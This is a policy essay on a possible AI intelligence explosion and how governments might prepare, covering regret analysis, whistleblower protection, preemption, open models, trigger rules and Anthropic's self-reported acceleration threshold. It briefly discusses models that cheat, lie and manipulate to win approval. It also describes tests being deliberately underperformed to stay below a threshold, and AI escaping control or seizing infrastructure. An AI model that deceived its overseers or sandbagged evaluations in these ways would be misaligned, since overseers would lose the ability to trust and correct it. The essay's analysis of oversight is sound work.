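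Luuk sees a dilemma for people who predict a sudden catastrophe through new physical inventions. Superintelligence has a large advantage only when most ideas are useless, but in the physical world it takes slow experiments to tell the useful ideas from the rest. If so, much of the older regulation would keep working. A company whose AI designed a thousand drugs in a day would still have to test them on patients and wait for the results, and the drug regulator could watch the trials as it does now.

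The simulation also suggests that an old safeguard, requiring authorisation, would slow a superintelligence more than it slows people. When Luuk made some steps wait for authorisation, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one in the digital case fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. This is because the superintelligent agent wastes so little time on bad ideas that it spends most of its time waiting for permission. Banks use the same safeguard when they require two people to approve a large payment, but Luuk notes that companies have commercial reasons to remove such delays.

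The limit of nine is less reassuring than it looks. It depends on a β of 0.1 for the ordinary researcher, and nobody has measured β in people. For an agent with a β of 0.0009, the limit would be 1,000, and in the simulation the superintelligence was up to 82 times as fast as such an agent. Even a ninefold advantage is close to the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues consider. The model also limits each agent to testing one idea at a time, whereas a company could run thousands of experiments at once or invent a quicker test.

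Luuk also accepts that tests in purely digital fields run at the speed of computers. AI research is mostly digital, though it may run short of computing power. Slow experiments in other fields would therefore not prevent an explosion inside AI companies, but they would make its effects uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development. Slow experiments also would not protect against harms that require no new discoveries, such as an AI taking control of an existing power grid.

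### Iron, railways and AI

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that anything unprecedented has begun. In Hyperdimensional (2026), Ball distinguishes two ways a technology can help improve itself. In weak recursion, people use a technology to make more and better versions of it. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, the technology plans its own successor and builds it without people. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened, and even people do not design better brains for their children.

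Ball regards METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled as good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers usually specified them, in pursuit of goals that managers had set. Ball adds that companies have greatly increased the computing power they use to run their AI, including for research, so the pace of progress may depend on how much money they can raise. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger for the process to sustain itself.

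If iron and railways are good comparisons, societies have lived with self-improving technologies for thousands of years, and the experience of regulating them should still be useful. But Ball's distinction is about who directs the research, while several of the lessons depend on how fast the research moves. An ironworker might have seen a few improvements to the furnace in a lifetime, while an AI company can use each new model to build the next within months. A law that takes 39 months will be out of date just as quickly whether people or machines choose the experiments.

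Ball accepts much of this. He thinks weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than it ever has, and could make the best systems considerably more dangerous in fields such as cryptography and chemistry. Weak recursion might even be enough for an intelligence explosion, which in Tadepalli's model does not require AI to do all the research.

It may also be hard to notice when weak recursion becomes strong. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that recursive self-improvement will not start at one fixed moment, though people may be able to say later that it has clearly begun. The Indian Express reports that METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" at Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarised the study as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training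 on its own, but that the pace could by default increase further. Ball reports that Anthropic has told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

Some forecasters have already changed their minds. Before the METR study, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought an AI that could take over AI research would most likely arrive around 2030. He now expects it in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a 2027 arrival at somewhat under 50%. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research. Lifland's group relied heavily on one very uncertain measurement, so its new dates may be too early. But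 Ball's evidence describes a single company in October 2026, and an agency that waited for proof of strong recursion might have little time left to act on it.

### Regulators with AI of their own

Regulators, too, could use AI to read thousands of public comments in an afternoon, check a draft rule against existing law, or search a company's logs for signs of trouble. If AI sped up regulators as much as it sped up research, the gap between law and technology need not widen. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building and testing tools for better decisions now, and to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

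Governments have found it difficult to judge how quickly to adopt AI. New York City introduced a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Narayanan and Kapoor think the city did not test it enough, and warn that such failures reduce public trust in government. They also think agencies are often too cautious. People already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because governments have been slow to offer anything similar, which leaves the job to less accountable companies.

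AI can also speed up only part of a regulator's work. The 58 American workplace safety standards took 93 months on average. If AI had done two thirds of that work instantly, they would still have taken 31 months on average. If AI were progressing ten times faster than it is now, it would make about 26 years of progress at today's pace in that time. The remaining third would probably include the parts that are hardest to speed up, such as hearings, negotiations and votes. AI could help much more with enforcing existing rules, because searching records takes a lot of labour but doesn't require much agreement.

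MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why a government could not always leave the hardest questions until it has much better AI to advise it. Some dangers would arrive first. For example, an AI that can help design a weapon might come before one that people can trust to advise on controlling that weapon. Some solutions are possible only before an explosion, such as an agreement to share power afterward. Every side has a reason to accept limits on the winner while nobody knows who will be ahead, but a side with a clear lead has much less reason to sign. Reforms of slow institutions also have to start early, because the institutions would carry them out at their usual pace.

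Officials would also need to know whether they could trust the adviser. Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. Such an adviser might tell a minister whatever was likely to win approval. The regulator's tools might also be older than the systems it regulates, because AI companies use their newest models internally before selling them.

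A regulator that removed every human delay would also lose chances to catch mistakes. Narayanan considers the human bottleneck in AI research essential to keeping control of it, and the same is true of government. The weeks officials spend reading and arguing about a proposal delay the law, but they also give people time to notice that the proposal is wrong.

### Which past cases to compare with

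These disagreements are partly about which past cases to compare AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity, computers and the internet, all of which took decades to change the economy. If AI does the same, a government could pass ten laws in succession, each taking as long as the EU's AI Act, before the change was complete.

The economist Robin Hanson compares the times when the whole economy began to grow faster. He estimates that it doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered and every 900 years after they took up farming, and that it has doubled about every 15 years since the rise of industry. Growth became more than 200 times faster with farming, then about 60 times faster again with industry. If a third jump were about as large as either of these, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Even at the slower rate, it would double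 13 times in the 39 months that the AI Act took.

A third jump would also undermine the argument from diffusion. Economic growth measures what people produce, so if an economy doubled every three months, its firms would already have adopted the new technology and reorganised around it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that both earlier jumps depended on slow reorganisation too, and that farming took thousands of years to spread.

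Hanson's comparison is a weak basis for a forecast, because it rests on only two jumps and the figures for prehistoric growth are largely guesswork. The jumps also offer little evidence about regulation. There were no regulatory agencies when farming began. Parliament did have time to respond to the industrial revolution, but it was slow. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, about sixty years after the first water-powered cotton mills. If the industrial transition took about two centuries, it lasted less than a quarter of the farming economy's 900-year doubling time. A new transition that took the same share of today's 15-year doubling time would last a little more than three years, about as long as the AI Act took to pass.

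Forecasters have overestimated AI progress in some periods and underestimated it in others. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped to make significant progress towards human-level AI with ten people in two months, and Good expected ultraintelligence before 2000. These predictions are a reason to doubt anyone who expects an explosion next year. But in recent years forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, as Naam admits while arguing against an explosion.

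Narayanan and Kapoor think that no useful reference class exists for the risks of AI. *At a glance* lists a July 2024 essay arguing that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident because millions of drivers have had them, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has a record of similar catastrophes from AI or a precise model of how one would happen. Experts' estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more.

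This is a good objection to a law justified by, say, a 10% chance of disaster, because the next expert might put the chance at 0.1%. But it counts equally against a confident claim that the risk is small. It also seems to conflict with their own comparison of AI to electricity. They could answer that they use history to understand how adoption works, not to estimate how often disasters happen. That distinction is fair, but it still requires AI to resemble electricity in the ways that matter, and AI might help design its successors without engineers, which electric motors never did.

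A separate comparison for each question would be better than one for AI as a whole. Electrification is a sensible guide to how quickly hospitals and factories will change, but a poor one to research inside an AI company, which can try out a better algorithm without new buildings or patients. Mathematics may be a closer comparison for that research, since mathematicians can also do much of their work without waiting for anything physical to be built or tested. Christiano considers mathematical research already automated by AI, and expects AI research to follow. But a computer can check a proof, whereas AI researchers often have to decide what counts as an improvement before they can test for it, and that part of the work may take longer to automate.

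## Policies that help whether or not an intelligence explosion comes

Governments have to choose AI policies before anyone knows which past technology AI will most resemble. They could bet on the future that seems most likely, or look for policies that work reasonably well whether AI brings steady progress, a step change or an intelligence explosion.

### Comparing policies by regret

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy robust if it stays helpful, or at least does no harm, when the assumptions behind it prove wrong. Decision theorists make this more exact by measuring regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a given future:

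regret = result of the best available policy − result of the chosen policy

A policy is robust if its regret stays below an agreed limit in every future that decision-makers take seriously.

The table compares four policies. Strict licensing would require companies to get approval before training a powerful model. Building government capacity means hiring experts, testing models and gathering information, while leaving most restrictions for later. Under wide open release, companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them. All the numbers are invented to illustrate the method, and lower is better. The last column is an average that assumes a 70% chance of steady progress, a 25% chance of a step change and a 5% chance of an explosion.

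| Policy | Steady progress | Step change | Intelligence explosion | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 10 | 15 | 100 | 100 | 15.8 |
| Strict licensing now | 60 | 25 | 0 | 60 | 48.3 |
| Building government capacity | 15 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 12.0 |
| Wide open release | 0 | 10 | 150 | 150 | 10.0 |

Average regret and expected value rank the policies in the same order, with open release first, followed by government capacity, no new rules and licensing. Minimax regret, a more cautious test, ranks policies by their largest regret, from smallest to largest. On that test, government capacity comes first, licensing second and open release last.

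The rankings differ because the average gives an explosion a weight of 5%, while minimax regret ignores probabilities. If the chance of an explosion rose from 5% to 7% and the chance of steady progress fell by the same amount, government capacity would rank above open release on the average too. Licensing would come first on the average only if the chance of an explosion were above 53%. Since nobody can estimate such chances reliably, a ranking that changes between 5% and 7% deserves little trust.

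The minimax regret result depends on uncertain estimates and on which policies are compared. Government capacity wins in the table only because its regret in an explosion is 30, which assumes that well-prepared officials would act in time. If they hesitated and the figure were 80, licensing would win. If the table also included a worldwide pause that did 60 points better than licensing in an explosion but terribly in the other futures, every other policy's regret in an explosion would rise by 60. Licensing's largest regret would still be 60, but government capacity's would be 90, so licensing would win even though neither policy had changed. Regret is therefore more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for making the final choice.

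Narayanan and Kapoor also object that expected-value calculations treat a restriction on people's freedom as one more downside to add up. They think a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This counts against licensing, which would bind even people who doubt that an explosion is possible, but hardly against hiring more experts.

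### Testing a plan against hundreds of futures

Real plans face many more than three futures. RAND's method, robust decision making, starts with a plan and uses a computer model to find the conditions under which it fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this helped a water agency in southern California, whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated cases, and in about 120 it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Costs were high when three things happened together: less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could reduce the number of expensive cases to about 30, without changing its first steps, by comparing supply with demand every five years and acting whenever the gap grew too large.

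Another of their examples shows how a single assumption can decide the answer. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewing federal terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption along with 16 others and found that the insurance would save taxpayers money if Congress paid almost any share of those losses.

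An estimate of what happens without AI rules could make a similar mistake by assuming that the government would still do nothing after a disaster. Winter and Bullock think an unprepared government would be more likely to regulate suddenly, harshly and badly. If so, the alternative to preparing is bad regulation later, so even people who dislike regulation have a reason to prepare.

RAND's method would be harder to apply to AI. Hydrologists have good models of how rain becomes groundwater, but nobody has an equally good model of how a licensing law would affect AI research. The water agency could also wait five years between checks, which would be far too long in an intelligence explosion.

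### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock call their strategy of preparing now and holding off on most restrictions "radical optionality". It rests on four assumptions:

- AI might bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI could do, what risks and benefits it would bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
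- Governments need years to build the institutions that could provide it.

None of these requires an intelligence explosion, though an explosion would make the last one much more important. They accept that most of the preparation would be unnecessary if AI progress levelled off.

The strategy is "radical" because it calls for governments to spend almost unlimited money and effort on it. Its proponents argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth its cost if it had a 5% chance of helping. This expected-value argument relies on a 5% estimate that is no better founded than other guesses about AI. They don't need the argument, because reporting rules and a testing agency cost little compared with a government's budget, so there would be little to regret even if these measures proved useless.

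Several of Winter and Bullock's measures would give officials better information. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies building the most advanced models report their safety tests and how they protected the models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock want companies to send detailed reports confidentially to the federal government and to publish information that is less sensitive.

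Officials also need the expertise to use what they receive. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much government money as its American counterpart. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the American centre a firm legal basis and more funds, and suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. Such a corps could work quickly, but many of its members might work for the companies they would be helping to regulate.

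They also want stronger protection against theft, because a company cannot usefully delay the release of a dangerous model that a foreign government has already stolen. The US government would write voluntary security standards and could require its contractors to follow them. Finally, they want to let agencies update legal definitions, to avoid fixed thresholds like the one in SB 1047.

### Protecting people who speak up

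An intelligence explosion would start inside a company, so its staff might be the first to know. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the law had given him little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

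California's SB 53 partly fills this gap, but Winter and Bullock note that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks, so an engineer who happened to notice a problem would not qualify. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but generally not those who report a danger that breaks no law. American railway workers already have broader protection, because federal law covers reports of any hazardous safety or security condition.

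The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers something similar. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

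The bill would help in any of the three futures, though perhaps less in an explosion than its supporters hope. An employee who reported a sudden acceleration of research might have to show that it posed a specific danger, because acceleration is not in itself a violation or a security weakness. There would also be fewer people to notice that something was wrong as AI did more of the research.

### Leaving the states free to act

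Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. Winter and Bullock expect it to do this eventually for the most advanced AI, because one set of national rules is better than fifty. They object to overriding state laws before any federal rules exist. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a broad ban on state regulation would probably stay in force for years before federal rules replaced the state laws. They say the United States has never overridden state laws on a new technology in this way. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban of this kind from a budget bill.

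The Trump administration has since tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the statement is a statute, and critics say that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

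Pressure has weakened or stopped state AI legislation that courts might have upheld. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill to make large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and to let whistleblowers sue. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and the senate did not pass it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

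The main federal proposal has changed direction. A June draft would have suspended, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Fiefia responded that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, instead proposed a federal minimum, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

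A federal minimum is the more robust choice, because a state could still respond if Congress got the rules wrong or failed to update them. But judges or officials would have to decide which state laws are stricter. New York's law, for example, is stricter than California's on incident reporting but weaker on whistleblower protection.

### What the preparation would cost

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation, so taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost. This is easy to believe for occasional reports and whistleblower protection, since companies would have to share information they mostly have and not punish staff who share it. Audits would cost more, but perhaps not much more if they are as cheap as Dean Ball thinks financial audits are. Rules that change how a company does its research, like the controls OpenAI adopted after the Hugging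 Face break-in, could be much more expensive.

Security is harder to judge. Voluntary standards place little burden on companies, partly because companies can ignore them. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service would probably require a company to vet its staff and limit access to its code and models, which could slow research. Winter and Bullock's claim may be true of the standards they propose, but not of the security those standards are meant to achieve.

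The largest dispute is over state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumption that businesses would adopt AI faster. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 passed in 2025, whereas Winter and Bullock focus mainly on rules for the few companies that build the most advanced models.

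The group's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument, that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. Some states, for instance, require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. But this is a reason for Congress to replace the particular laws that conflict, and Winter and Bullock also support doing that. The bills in Utah and Congress would have covered only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, so few small businesses would have had to comply.

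### Who would control the new powers

Winter and Bullock accept that a government that is better at regulating might regulate too much. They answer that the measures they propose mostly produce knowledge, which is harder to abuse than a power to ban things, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies.

Events in June 2026 suggest that the government can already take drastic action without radical optionality. The Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. More expertise might have helped officials act more carefully, although it would not have stopped them from acting for bad reasons.

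Another objection is that flexible rules are less democratic. An agency can change a definition faster if it skips public comment, but the public then loses its chance to object. Winter and Bullock reply that Congress can keep such powers narrow, and that an unprepared government might do something much less democratic, such as rushing to build advanced AI in a secret military project. Their reply works well for hiring and testing, which take no decisions away from voters, but less well for definitions, because whoever decides which companies a law covers has power over them.

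The main concern behind the proposals is that a government could use AI to entrench itself. They therefore leave out wider emergency powers, even though such powers would be useful in a fast-moving disaster. They also include testing whether AI systems refuse illegal orders, and banning officials from using systems that fail.

Supervision by elected politicians does not solve this problem if the threat comes from the White House. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, pointed out that the Supreme Court had ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president in June, and thought this would make it hard to build expert staff at the agency. Congress and the courts would then have to provide most of the restraint, and both could be too slow in an intelligence explosion. Public reporting would help a little, since a president cannot easily hide what companies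 have already published.

### Making society harder to break

Narayanan and Kapoor reach many of the same proposals from the opposite expectation about AI. They want governments to aim for resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep essential functions going. Officials would act before anything went wrong, as with precaution, but they would try to limit the damage from many possible shocks instead of predicting and preventing one. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

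- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building technical and political capacity, through research on risks, transparency rules, expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI
- direct protection, such as early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection, legal protection for researchers, and help for defenders who want to use AI
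- spreading AI and control over it, through competition, open models, wide access for defenders, and several regulators instead of one

They think the first three groups of policies would help however AI develops, and hope people who fear superintelligence can support them too. Winter and Bullock's proposals on reporting, whistleblowers and expertise fall within these groups. Encouragingly, writers who expect such different futures want many of the same policies.

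Most of the measures are probably "no regret" in the sense that they would do little harm, but some would also do little good in an explosion. A campaign to teach people about AI could take years, and early warning is useful only if someone can act on it. Helping defenders adopt AI carries some risk, because a hospital or power company that relied on an AI to protect its network would be badly exposed if that AI proved untrustworthy. Older defences, such as controls on dangerous biological materials, avoid this problem. Those controls work against terrorists whether or not they use AI, and would be worth having even if AI progress stopped.

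### What had become law by December 2026

Both programmes are further along in the states and the EU than in Congress. The table shows governments' progress as of early December.

| Measure | In law | Voluntary or still proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | California and the EU; New York from January 2027 | A federal duty, in the FRONTIER Act |
| Whistleblower protection specific to AI | California, for staff who handle catastrophic risks; the EU, for violations of the AI Act | Federal protection, in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
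| Testing by the US government | No general duty on companies | Voluntary review before release, under a presidential order of June 2026 |
| Protecting models from theft | No general federal standard | Reporting rules for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers, in a Senate bill |

Saxena reports that Illinois also has a safety law for the most advanced AI. The Senate bill on theft, S. 5601, would make the Pentagon's AI suppliers describe how they vet staff and protect model weights, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours (The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026)).

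The FRONTIER Act would go beyond preparation by letting the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The revised version would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Existing reporting laws largely miss this research. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may improve the bill's chances, but Trahan's Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

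### Open models and concentrated control

For some choices, no option works well both with and without an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they argue that keeping it in a few hands would worsen the dangers they consider more likely, such as monopoly and abuse of power. They doubt that a compromise would work.

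"AI as Normal Technology" argues strongly against nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can have powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and the cost of building it keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh controls. Criminals would ignore licences. If most businesses relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that counted on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone stole a model.

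These are good reasons not to rely on nonproliferation for decades, but weaker reasons not to use it to gain a few months. The American rule on renting chips seems likely to delay some Chinese models by that much. At today's pace, a three-month delay may not matter much, but in an intelligence explosion, three months could bring years' worth of progress. Controls that are hardly worth the trouble without an explosion might therefore be valuable in one, if governments could enforce them for that long.

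Even in an intelligence explosion, whether to limit how many owners powerful models have depends on which danger is greater. Every additional owner increases the risk that AI escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon. But additional owners may also be the best protection against one company or government using AI to seize power, because they could monitor the leader and resist it.

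Narayanan and Kapoor recommend spreading AI cautiously for now and being ready to change course. But a government that changed its mind could stop only future releases, because nobody can recall weights that people have already copied. Concentrated control is also hard to undo, because the companies and officials who benefit from it would fight to keep it.

A partial answer is to ask how much a release adds to what people can already do. An open model no better than those already available adds little danger in any future, while the first open model able to help design a virus could add a great deal. Companies can also give defenders access to a powerful model without publishing it. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first, according to Lau and colleagues. A company can later withdraw such access, but someone has to choose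 the partners, and a government could use that choice to reward its friends.

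## Rules agreed in advance to slow or stop an intelligence explosion

Even a legislature that moved as fast as California's did with SB 53 would be too late in an intelligence explosion. Governments would have to decide beforehand how to respond to one. They could adopt a trigger rule, also called an if-then commitment, which takes effect only when a stated condition is met. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence arrives.

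The trading halt introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010 is an example of a rule agreed in advance. It specifies what to measure (the change in a share's price), the threshold (10%), who decides whether the threshold has been crossed (the exchange), what happens then (trading in that share stops) and when the halt ends (after five minutes). A similar rule for AI would need to specify the same five things.

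A rule for halting AI research would be much harder to write than one for halting trading in a share. Share prices are public, but experts disagree about how to measure the pace of AI progress. A five-minute trading halt also costs traders little, whereas a halt in research could make a company lose its lead. Legislators might therefore attach mild actions to sensitive triggers and reserve severe actions for triggers that are hard to set off by accident.

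### A doubling that starts a review

Suppose a law requires an outside review whenever a company's rate of progress doubles (the numbers here are invented). The law measures progress by the best score that any of the company's models, released or not, gets on an index combining many tests. That score used to rise by 15 points a year, so the company crosses the threshold if it gains 15 points in six months. An independent evaluator runs the tests and decides whether the company has crossed it. If so, reviewers have 30 days to find out what happened, and the company may not give its automated researchers more computing power. This restriction ends when the reviewers find that people can still oversee the work, or after 90 days unless a regulator renews it.

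The evaluator cannot measure the gain exactly. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the company is progressing at 1.5 times the old pace. It would gain about 11 points in six months, but there would be an 11% chance that the evaluator measured 15 or more and raised a false alarm. Averaging over a longer period makes a false alarm less likely, because the gain is larger while the error stays the same size. But it delays a true alarm, because the slow months before the acceleration lower the average.

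The table shows this trade-off. The delays assume that the evaluator checks constantly and makes no errors.

| Averaging period | Chance of a false alarm at 1.5 times the old pace | Delay if the pace jumps to 2.5 times | Delay if the pace jumps to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27% | 2 months | 10 days |
| 6 months | 11% | 4 months | 20 days |
| 12 months | under 1% | 8 months | 40 days |

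A sudden tenfold acceleration would set off even the slowest version of the alarm within 40 days, but by then the company would have made as much progress as it previously made in 13 months. A milder acceleration could go unnoticed for most of a year. Real alarms might go off even later, because scores rise in steps as companies finish new models.

The rule could also fail even with perfect measurements. A company might double its pace by buying far more chips, triggering the rule with little help from AI. If the action is only a review, this false alarm does little harm, because the reviewers find the chips and the restriction ends. But if human researchers ran short of ideas and AI made up the difference, the score would rise at its usual pace and the rule would stay inactive, even though AI was doing much of the work.

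Companies would have reasons to stay below the threshold. A company could leave a strong model untested until the next period, or train it to do slightly worse on the tests. Evaluators have more practice at catching inflated scores than deflated ones, because companies normally want high scores. A company could also argue for a baseline that included an unusually fast year, which would raise the threshold. Embedded evaluators would make it harder to hide a model but would not settle a dispute over the baseline.

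The estimated speed-up can depend heavily on the method used to measure it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate in METR's study of Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A company that could pick its own method could therefore report almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. The estimate also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz reports that it rose from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's own documents to about 1.9 once METR added newer internal models. A law would need to fix both the method and the set of models in advance, and include a way to revise them.

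### Anthropic sets off its own alarm

Anthropic has a trigger much like this one in its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One of two ways the company could cross its threshold for automated AI research would be for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

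The other way is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

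Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms each give a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold together. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Researchers who got twice as much done would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version covers the case in which AI hides a slowdown. If overall progress is constant or slowing, the threshold does not apply, because Anthropic would have reason to expect that trend to continue. The company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

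Four months later Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing the company made before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. By then the filing also said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November the company said that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

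Anthropic may have been late to announce that it had crossed the threshold. METR considers it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not. On 6 November, four days before the announcement, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If the July date is right, the announcement came nearly four months late. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a delay that long would cover more than three years of progress at today's pace.

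A company that can act on its expectations is less likely to act too late, because it doesn't have to wait for finished models to confirm them. But outsiders can't check a forecast they can't see. Anthropic's filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, and METR lists forecasts among the evidence it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could just as easily forecast less acceleration.

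Anthropic was bound by the rule and also judged its own compliance. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball predicts that without trusted outside auditors, people will settle ambiguities in such policies "by arguing about them on the internet". OpenAI had already faced such arguments after it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What follows from crossing the threshold

Anthropic's policy commits it to ambitious security projects and to what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, but does not require it to slow down. In that state, the company would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to study its models' tendencies systematically and to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so.

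Anthropic must publish its progress and submit its reports to at least one outside reviewer. The reviewer receives a nearly complete version and has about 30 days to comment in public. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer cannot veto anything, and the final decision rests with Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that competitors create anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

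It is unclear when the strictest review duty begins. It applies when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic said on 9 November that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold, but the next day's announcement was about the company's progress as a whole. Zinner reports that Anthropic is still working out the implications.

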